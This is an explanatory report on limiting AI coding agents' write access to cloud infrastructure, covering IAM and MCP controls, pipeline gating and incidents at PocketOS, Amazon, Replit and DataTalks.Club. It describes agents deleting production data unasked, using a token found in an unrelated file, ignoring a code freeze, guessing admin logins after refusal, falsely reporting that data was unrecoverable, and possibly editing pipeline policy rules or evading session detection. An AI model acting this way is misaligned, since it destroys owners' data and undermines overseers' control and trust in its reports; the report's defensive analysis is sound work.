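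AWS also suggests removing the shell from agents that need only the MCP server. This is practical for a hosted agent that reports on storage costs, but few engineers would accept a coding agent without a shell, because it couldn't run a program's tests.

A policy is more effective if it requires the keys before granting access. Another of Amazon's examples allows operations on Kubernetes clusters only if the second key names the server for Amazon's Kubernetes service. A shell command carries no such key, so AWS refuses it unless another policy grants the same permission. For a role that only agents use, this blocks the shell commands that a rule denying access through the server would miss. The restriction fails if the agent can switch to the engineer's own profile, as it usually can on her laptop.

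These conditions are easy to get wrong. The example comes with a second rule, meant to stop agents from managing clusters through Amazon's other MCP servers. In *Understanding IAM for Managed AWS MCP Servers*, that rule denies cluster operations whenever the key does not equal the right server's name. AWS treats a missing key as not equal, so the rule would also block an engineer who types the command herself. The version in Amazon's security guidance avoids this by applying only to requests that came through an MCP server.

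Some older rules for keeping agents out have silently stopped working. AWS originally had separate permissions for using its MCP server, and a company could deny them to block agents. According to AWS's troubleshooting page, those permissions no longer have any effect, even in a deny rule. A company that relied on such a rule is no longer blocking the server unless it has rewritten the rule with the new keys.

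The MCP route can also hide a change from the people watching the audit log. According to Amazon's security guidance, CloudTrail classifies calls passed on by Amazon's MCP servers as data events, which customers have to turn on logging for. Many trails leave data events out. Such a trail will record a security group edit that an agent makes from a shell, but not the same edit made through the MCP server, which AWS recommends. A company that uses CloudTrail to detect out-of-band changes should turn on data events before it lets agents use the server.

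### Recognising an agent that uses the shell

Steele has built a demonstration that covers part of the gap. A coding agent usually puts identifying information in the environment variables of the commands it runs, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. Claude Code, for instance, sets one containing its session ID. On Steele's Mac, the AWS command-line tool gets its credentials from a small program that looks for these variables. The program sends what it finds to an identity provider, which includes it in the token it issues. AWS then copies the agent's name and session into CloudTrail.

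An agent could try to make the program give a false report. Apple's App Attest, which arrived on Macs with macOS 27 in 2026, lets the identity provider verify that a report came from an unaltered copy of the program. A policy can then let an engineer open certain files but refuse an agent working from the same laptop, even if the agent uses the shell.

The tool's weak point is detection, which Steele calls best-effort because an agent could start a command with the identifying variables removed and detach it from its parent process. He designed the tool to improve operations rather than to lock anything down, and AI wrote the code, which he hasn't reviewed closely. The tool would help an investigator find out which session deleted a bucket, but it would be a poor way to stop an agent that was looking for a way around a refusal.

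### Google's and Microsoft's equivalents

A caller needs a separate permission to use Google Cloud's MCP servers, as well as the usual permissions for the resource, according to Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management*. The call fails if either is missing. An administrator can deny the MCP permission for any tool that isn't labelled read-only, and Google's example treats a tool with no label as one that can write. According to Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use*, this is meant to stop AI applications from modifying or deleting resources.

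Google checks these labels only against the MCP permission, so an administrator can't attach them to the permission to delete a database, whereas AWS allows this with its keys. Google's rule also has the same gap as Amazon's, because an agent that runs Google's command-line tool in a shell isn't making an MCP call and doesn't need the MCP permission. The rules don't cover MCP servers from other companies either, or Google's own server for Resource Manager, the service that organises projects and folders. Google checks the MCP permission on a project, and calls to the Resource Manager server don't belong to one.

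The Azure MCP Server had 276 tools for 57 Azure services in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Azure MCP Server 2.0 Stable Release for Self-Hosted Agentic Cloud Automation* (2026). It uses either the developer's own Azure credentials or a managed identity, which Azure provides for a program. The roles assigned to that identity limit what the agent can do.

Microsoft's closest equivalent to Amazon's keys is Conditional Access, which controls whether Entra ID issues an access token. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* distinguishes agents by whose identity they use. If an agent has its own, an administrator can block it from a resource. If it acts on behalf of a signed-in user, the token belongs to the user, so the policy has to apply to the user, not the agent. Entra ID evaluates the policy when someone requests a token, typically after the old one expires.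 Using a valid token to delete a database doesn't trigger a new evaluation, and Conditional Access doesn't apply at all to an agent that authenticates with an API key.

Azure's deny policies and Google Cloud's custom constraints make up for some of this because they also apply to changes an agent makes from a shell, and administrators don't have to detect the agent first. For the few rules that nobody should break, checking the content of a change is a better defence than trying to tell agents from people.

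AWS is trying another approach with Greenlight, a service in preview since December 1, 2026. Customers write rules for their agents in ordinary language, and the service turns them into formal rules. It then uses automated reasoning, which is based on mathematical proof, to verify that agents can't break them. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) presents the service as a way to let agents work without constantly waiting for human approval.

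A proof shows that an agent will obey the formal rule, but the rule may still be wrong. The rule "Never delete production data" depends on how the service identifies production data, so it would not cover a mislabelled database. Before relying on Greenlight for infrastructure, a customer should also find out whether its rules apply to commands that an agent runs in a shell.

### Letting the agent propose and the pipeline apply

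A company can instead give the agent a role that can read production settings but not change them, and permission to push a branch to the code repository. When the engineer asks for access to her server, the agent reads the security group, edits the Terraform file and opens a pull request, which goes through the pipeline like anyone else's.

If the agent writes 0.0.0.0/0 into the file, the OPA rule rejects the plan. If the agent then tries to make the change from the command line, AWS refuses because the agent's role is read-only. The pipeline check works here because the agent has no other way to make the change.

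A policy check in the pipeline is effective only if the agent can't change it. OPA rules are text files, and an agent trying to get a plan through might edit the rule along with the Terraform code. If the pipeline loads its rules from the branch it is testing, the plan will then pass. The pipeline should load its rules from a protected branch or a separate repository, and the security team should have to approve any edit to them.

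The files that define the pipeline need the same protection. An agent that can push a branch can usually add a deployment job to it, and that job gets write access if the pipeline's AWS role accepts any branch. Running a Terraform plan carries a similar risk because the code can start other programs during the plan. The job that plans unreviewed branches should therefore have read-only credentials, and only the job that applies merged code should have write access.

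GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests. But if an agent opens a pull request under its own account, the engineer who gave it the task can approve it without a second person seeing the change. A company that wants two people to look at each production change has to require an approval from someone other than that engineer.

Even an agent with read-only access can change production if it finds a key with write access in the data it can read. AWS's sample code for restricting an agent uses its ready-made ReadOnlyAccess policy. IAMTrail's *ReadOnlyAccess* rates that policy high risk because it allows the holder to read the environment variables of Lambda functions, where credentials often are, and stored parameters, including encrypted ones if the encryption key's policy permits. The policy also allows the holder to read every file in every storage bucket, which may include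 Terraform state files containing passwords. IAMTrail suggests a narrower policy, ViewOnlyAccess, for people who only need to see the configuration, and it seems a better starting point for agents too.

### What the arrangement costs

The main drawback of sending an agent's changes through the pipeline is delay. If an agent tries ten values for a scaling factor and each takes 15 minutes to plan, review and apply, the work takes two and a half hours. With direct access, the agent could make each change in seconds. A separate test account avoids much of the delay, because the agent can have write access there, experiment, and send only the final value through the pipeline. This won't help if the problem appears only under production traffic.

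Reviewers can also become the bottleneck. If an agent opens 40 pull requests a day and each needs ten minutes of attention, reviewing them would take nearly seven hours. Reviewers would probably start approving changes hastily. A team could let low-risk plans pass automatically, as in Open Policy Agent's scoring example, and have people review only plans that delete resources or change permissions.

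During an outage, a read-only agent can still search logs, compare live settings with the code and draft a fix. An engineer can then apply the fix through peer approval or emergency access, if either is available. In Pulumi's survey, only 12% of respondents described their AI monitoring as fully autonomous. Another 31% said it fixes problems after somebody approves, and for the rest it only raises alerts or suggests fixes.

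A company can also allow a few direct writes. DevToCash's *Build a Credential Rotation Agent* (2026) describes an agent that looks for old access keys and proposes most of its changes as Terraform pull requests. The only direct change it can make is to set a key's status to inactive, after someone approves. This is sensible because an engineer can reactivate the key at once but cannot restore a deleted one. Deactivating a key that a program still uses can cause an outage, however, so the agent first works out who uses it.

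### Which arrangement companies use

Amazon's and Microsoft's MCP servers let an agent change resources directly if its credentials permit, while Pulumi's agent, Neo, waits for approval before it touches production. In Pulumi's survey, 12% of engineers use Neo for infrastructure work, 62% use GitHub Copilot and 56% use Claude Code. Copilot and Claude Code can both edit Terraform files or run cloud commands, so these figures don't show how often agents change infrastructure directly.

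Of the respondents, 81% let agents change production, with or without approval, but only 29% use AI to write infrastructure code. If they answered consistently, at least 52% let agents change production but don't use AI to write infrastructure code. Some of these agents may start pipeline runs on code that people wrote, while others presumably call the cloud API directly.

The 52% is only a rough minimum, because Pulumi's figures don't fit together well. One chart shows that agents do at least half of the infrastructure work for 45% of respondents. Another presents the same percentages as the share of infrastructure code that AI generates. Only 29% of respondents use AI to write such code at all, which is hard to reconcile with the second chart.

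## What do incidents involving AI agents show?

In the best-documented cases, which involve PocketOS, Amazon, Replit and DataTalks.Club, an AI agent used valid credentials to delete production infrastructure or data, apparently without needing a second person's approval. For each case, this section covers whose credentials the agent used, which gate the organisation had, what check the change had to pass, and which available check would have stopped it.

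### PocketOS: a token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its production database on a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, a hosting provider. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that volume.

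The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, where the company tests changes, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found an API token in a file unrelated to the task and used it to send Railway a single request, which took nine seconds to delete the production database and the backups stored on the same volume.

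PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token gave access to the whole account. Railway checked that the token was valid and carried out the deletion. Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), explains that the API treated the agent like any deployment script. Someone who deleted the same volume from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the API, which agents and scripts use, had no such delay. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

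Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane says every Railway token effectively has administrator access. Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make this option obvious. Both may be partly right, because the limits Abdelwahab describes for ordinary tokens restrict which resources a token can reach, while Crane wanted a token that could only manage domains. A token restricted to staging would have saved the database. But if PocketOS needed the token to manage domains on its live service, a token restricted to production might still have let the agent delete the production volume.

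PocketOS's surest protection would have been to keep the token out of any file the agent could read. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but they didn't prevent the deletion, and the agent later listed the rules it had broken. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation is plausible, but the agent gave it afterward in answer to a question, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

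Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. His first suggestion, typing the volume's name, probably doesn't meet that requirement, because an agent that can find a volume's ID can usually find its name. An approval request sent to someone's phone would be much better.

The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April 2026. Crane places it the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists the same date. Crane was still writing more than 30 hours later, so the date of his post is at least a day after the incident.

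The accounts of the recovery were written at different times. When Crane wrote, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup and had lost every reservation made since. Abdelwahab, writing later, says Railway has recovered the database and PocketOS has all its data back. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry, still lists significant data loss. Railway has an interest in reporting a full recovery, but Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, also conclude that it recovered the data from its own backups. The loss was probably temporary, though PocketOS's customers spent at least a weekend rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails.

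### Amazon: a missing approval or a misconfigured role

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, failed in one region for 13 hours. The outage mainly affected China. The Financial Times attributed it to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the newspaper's four sources said that engineers had let Kiro make some changes and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

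Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated such tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. Futurism's *Internal Saboteur* adds that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval for the change, though this is usually required.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It called the interruption brief, said no customer had asked about it, and denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. The Stack quoted the company as saying that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

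These accounts are easier to reconcile than the dispute makes them seem. Amazon didn't address in its reply whether Kiro deleted the environment. If it did, the request passed a permission check because the role allowed the deletion. The missing check was review by a second person in the employees' account and a narrower role in Amazon's. Either would probably have stopped the change, if the second person understood what Kiro was about to do.

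Amazon's new safeguards include mandatory peer review for production access. This fits the employees' account rather well, and it would be a strange response if the role were the only problem. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't define a "peer" or say whether the review covers access by an agent. Approving access is also a weaker control than approving a change, because a colleague who lets an engineer into production for an hour may never see the command that her agent runs.

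Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. A senior employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without intervention. So either somebody had turned the prompts off, or somebody approved the deletion. Even an approval would not have been a second review, because the person answering the prompt was the one who had given Kiro the task.

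Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. This makes the missing check more important, because without it any person or tool using that role could delete the environment. But an engineer with the same access would not necessarily have chosen to delete a production environment to fix a fault.

### Replit: a freeze that existed only in words

Replit's customers build applications by instructing an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was using the service during a declared code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent deleted his production database, although he had told it many times to make no changes without permission. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. Kaya and colleagues, drawing on the two men's posts, report that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback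 was impossible, but Replit's rollback feature restored the data.

The agent had working credentials for the production database. The freeze was an instruction to a language model, and nothing in the database or the platform enforced it. The only check was whether the login permitted the commands. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classes the agent as semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each one.

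This deletion happened inside the database, where checks on the cloud API don't apply. The most useful safeguard available was a separate development database. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by rebuilding the incident offline in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They gave current models a repository under a code freeze and asked for a bug fix. The application's tests recreated a table in the production database, so an agent that ran the tests to check its fix wiped 1,206 records. In a second version, the only change was that the tests used a temporary database.

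The models wiped the production records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions with the temporary one. This is good evidence that the shared database was dangerous and that using a separate one would have prevented this kind of loss. The researchers couldn't determine which command Replit's agent ran in 2025 because they had no access to the company's logs.

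Narrower database permissions might have helped less than one would expect. Kaya and colleagues ran small open-weight models on tasks with hidden hazards, first with each database's default login and then with the restricted login its vendor recommends. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, two common databases, the restricted login stopped agents from dropping whole tables but barely changed the loss of original records. An application needs permission to delete individual rows, so an agent with the application's login can still delete all of them.

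### DataTalks.Club: Terraform without a pipeline

In the fourth case, the agent used the approved kind of tool. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the free data engineering course provider DataTalks.Club, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* on his blog, alexeyondata.

On 26 February 2026, he was moving another website to AWS with Claude Code's help. He added the new site to the Terraform project that already managed the course platform, which would save him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent had advised him to keep the two separate.

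Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to create everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He told the agent to find and delete them with the AWS command line.

Meanwhile Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole production platform. It then output a message saying it would use "terraform destroy" because this was cleaner than deleting resources one at a time. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and didn't intervene. Terraform deleted the database, the automated snapshots, the private network, the load balancers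 and the rest of the course platform.

The agent presumably used Grigorev's own AWS credentials, since it worked on his computer. AWS checked that the credentials permitted each deletion. There was no pipeline or second reviewer. In his timeline, Grigorev attributes the loss to an auto-approve command, which makes Terraform act without its usual confirmation prompt.

Running an IaC tool from a laptop doesn't make a change gated. Terraform normally shows its plan before destroying anything, and this one would have listed the production database. But Grigorev had let the agent run both the plan and apply steps, so no one had to read the plan first.

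Terraform probably made the accident worse. The agent had to name each resource it deleted through the AWS command line, but a single Terraform command covered everything in the state file, and the agent had just swapped in the wrong file. A policy test that rejected any Terraform plan that deleted a database would have caught this, as would a person who read the list of planned deletions. Deletion protection would have kept the database from being deleted, although Terraform could still have removed much of the platform around it.

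Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection, moved the state file to shared storage and set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night a program restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query to check that it works. Agents no longer run his Terraform commands.

AWS support found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows.

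### GitLab in 2017: the same mistake by hand

Similar incidents happened before AI agents were involved. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes one that began in the evening, when GitLab.com's main database was under heavy load and its standby copy had fallen behind. To restart the copying, an engineer had to empty the database directory on the standby server, but he emptied the one on the main server instead. He noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, which had already removed about 300 GB.

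The backups failed as well. The daily backup program was the wrong version for the database and had been stopping with an error, and the mail system had rejected the emails that reported it. GitLab hadn't enabled disk snapshots for the database servers because it assumed the other backups were enough. Most of the data was saved only because an engineer had happened to take a snapshot for a test about six hours earlier. GitLab.com was down for about 18 hours, and the company lost roughly six hours of changes, affecting some 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts.

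| Case | Credentials | Gate | Check before the change | Available check that would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Account-wide token found in a file | None on the API route | Railway verified the token | Token restricted to staging, or kept out of the agent's reach |
| Amazon | Engineer's role, broader than expected | Second approval, reportedly not required | Permission check | Narrower role or a second approval |
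| Replit | Production database login | Freeze stated in instructions only | Database permissions | Separate development database |
| DataTalks.Club | Operator's AWS access | None | Permission check | Plan review, or deletion protection for the database |
| GitLab | Engineer's server login | None | Server permissions | Clearer labelling of the servers, perhaps |

GitLab's engineer confused two servers, the agent at PocketOS confused two environments, and the agent at DataTalks.Club confused two sets of resources. All three had permission to do the damage. In each case, the ordinary backups were missing or were lost with the data, and the owner discovered this only when trying to restore them.

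The speed of the PocketOS deletion came more from the interface than from the use of an agent. Railway carried out a single API request at once, so nobody could have interrupted it, and a person who sent the same request by mistake would have lost the volume just as quickly. GitLab's engineer, by contrast, could interrupt the deletion there because the command was removing files one after another.

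### What agents do differently

The PocketOS agent differs most clearly from GitLab's engineer in how it got its access. The engineer used a login he was supposed to have, for a task that required it. The agent lacked the access for what it was trying to do, so it searched for a credential and used a token that its owner had created for another purpose. An impatient engineer might do the same, but would be more likely to know what the token was for and to expect trouble for using it.

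Kaya and colleagues observed similar behaviour in experiments where they put an administrator's password in a table that agents could read. Agents with restricted logins used the password in 24 of 4,032 trials, usually after the database had refused a request. That is rare overall, but most agents never saw the password. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, saw it in 70 trials and used it in 20, while another, Granite-4.1-8B, never saw it. In a task designed to tempt agents with the password, none found it, but in 127 of 288 trials they tried to guess an administrator's login, and the database refused every guess.

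These models were small and far weaker than the ones companies use for infrastructure work. A stronger model might be more careful with a password it finds, or better at finding one, but in either case it may keep trying after being denied access.

Agents also report their own mistakes less reliably than people do. GitLab's engineers asked for help on the company chat when they realised what had happened, while Replit's agent wrongly told its user that he couldn't get his data back. In at least 20% of the damaging trials in Kaya and colleagues' study, the agent left no usable account of the damage, usually because it ran out of turns before writing its report, which is a limit of the experiment. But in at least 4% of the reports they did write, agents missed or denied the change. Operators should therefore use the audit log to find out what an agent did.

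Disobedience seems to be less typical than the Replit case suggests. Wang and colleagues collected 72 incidents in which agents caused real harm, and an agent broke an explicit rule in only seven. More often, the agent acted on the wrong target (23 cases) or took a drastic step that a person would have needed permission for (21). No attacker was involved in 62 of the 72 incidents. The typical agent was doing what its task called for and overlooked an ordinary hazard, such as a shared database.

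A filter that looks for malicious instructions would find nothing in most of these cases. When Wang and colleagues added a confirmation step to some of their rebuilt incidents, the five models they tested caused no harm. But a program played the person confirming, and it approved only what the task required. People are less reliable than that. Grigorev was watching his agent and read its announcement, but he let the deletion go ahead.

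In another experiment, the agent saw a warning after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would delete production data. Harm fell for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left harm between 83% and 98%. However, someone has to know about the hazard to write the warning, and a team that knows its tests delete production data would do better to fix the tests.

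After its own accident, GitLab decided to concentrate on recovery and on making clear which server an engineer was using, instead of blocking commands, because a block protects only against mistakes somebody has foreseen. The agent cases partly support this decision. Kaya and colleagues point out that at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the data survived in a layer the agent couldn't reach. In two of the three cases, though, that layer was a copy the customer hadn't known about or couldn't restore without the provider's help, and the businesses that depended on the data had to manage without it for a day or more. Backups also can't undo the harm if an agent opens port 22 and an intruder copies the data before someone closes it.

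### Collections of cases

Four cases can show how a failure happens but not how often, so several groups have collected more. Cyera, which sells data security software, reported 188 cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, used a language model to sort 7,246 public records, reviewed the results by hand and kept 344 cases relevant to companies.

It isn't clear what the 188 are, because the report describes them in one place as incidents in which an AI system harmed an organisation without an outside attacker, and in another as cases that involved production environments. Its three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, a total of 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. The largest category also includes robotaxis that stranded passengers and trading programs that lost money. The most relevant figure for infrastructure is probably the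 65 deletion incidents, but these include deletions of ordinary files and code as well as of databases and cloud resources.

Individual entries need checking too. Halamish and Tokarev write that PocketOS permanently lost some data, which contradicts Railway's account. They also count two AI-related outages at AWS, although Amazon denies the second. Wang and colleagues compared 253 incident records with the most detailed source they could find for each. They confirmed 168 and corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or a model's name. Seven remained unconfirmed and two conflicted with their sources. In one of those two, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television series, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

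Companies also influence what gets recorded as an AI incident. Fortune (2026) describes internal Amazon documents that originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss them. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI wasn't the cause. A researcher using the original version would count more AI incidents than one using the edited version.

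Some incidents appear in no collection. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) compared two public databases of AI incidents. One had 20 entries with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, but only six incidents appeared in both. If the databases had collected incidents independently, the standard estimate of the total would be 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53, of which they contained 30. The true number is probably higher, because both databases rely on media reports, so they tend to include the same prominent incidents and miss any that the media didn't report.

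Some harmful changes go unnoticed even by the people who own the infrastructure. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched 16,586 problem reports about coding tools on GitHub and confirmed 547 safety failures. In one, a developer asked Claude Code to set up Azure infrastructure for a small development dataset. The agent chose a database meant for large companies, at $375 a month, and created duplicates of other services. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for a setup that should have cost about $30. Someone might have questioned the choice on the first day if a plan had listed the database's price tier.

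A more basic problem is that all these collections count only failures and leave out the changes agents made without harm. Suppose Cyera's 188 cases were complete and all concerned infrastructure. If agents had made 10 million infrastructure changes in that period, about one in 53,000 would have gone wrong. If they had made a billion, it would be about one in 5.3 million. Nobody has published the number of changes, so the actual rate is unknown. There is also no matching count for engineers, so the 188 cases don't show whether agents are safer or more dangerous than engineers.

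Selective reporting also hides the checks that work. If deletion protection stops an agent from deleting a database, the engineer sees an error message and carries on, and no journalist reports it. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, make this point about their own registry of 487 records and warn against using it to estimate failure rates or the value of controls. For 390 of the records, the sources don't show how any control performed.

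They also show how much such percentages depend on who publishes. In 336 of their records, a generative AI system took the action itself, and 24% of these involved real harm rather than a demonstration. When they removed the ten websites that supplied the most records, the share rose to 40%. It rose because some of those websites belong to researchers who publish many demonstrations, not because agents had become more dangerous.

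The rise in reported incidents calls for the same caution. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. Wang and colleagues counted 63 eligible incidents in 2025 and 136 in the first ten months of 2026. More companies were using agents by then, the agents had wider permissions, and reporters had learned to look for such stories. Each of these factors would raise the count even if the risk per infrastructure change had stayed the same or fallen.

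Experiments do allow researchers to calculate a failure rate. Across all the incidents that Wang and colleagues recreated, the five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions, depending on the model, compared with at most 1% when the researchers removed the hazard. But the hazards were all ones that had already caused an accident or that researchers had shown could cause one, so the higher figures give the chance of harm once an agent meets such a hazard. Calculating a rate for real infrastructure changes would also require knowing how often agents meet one.
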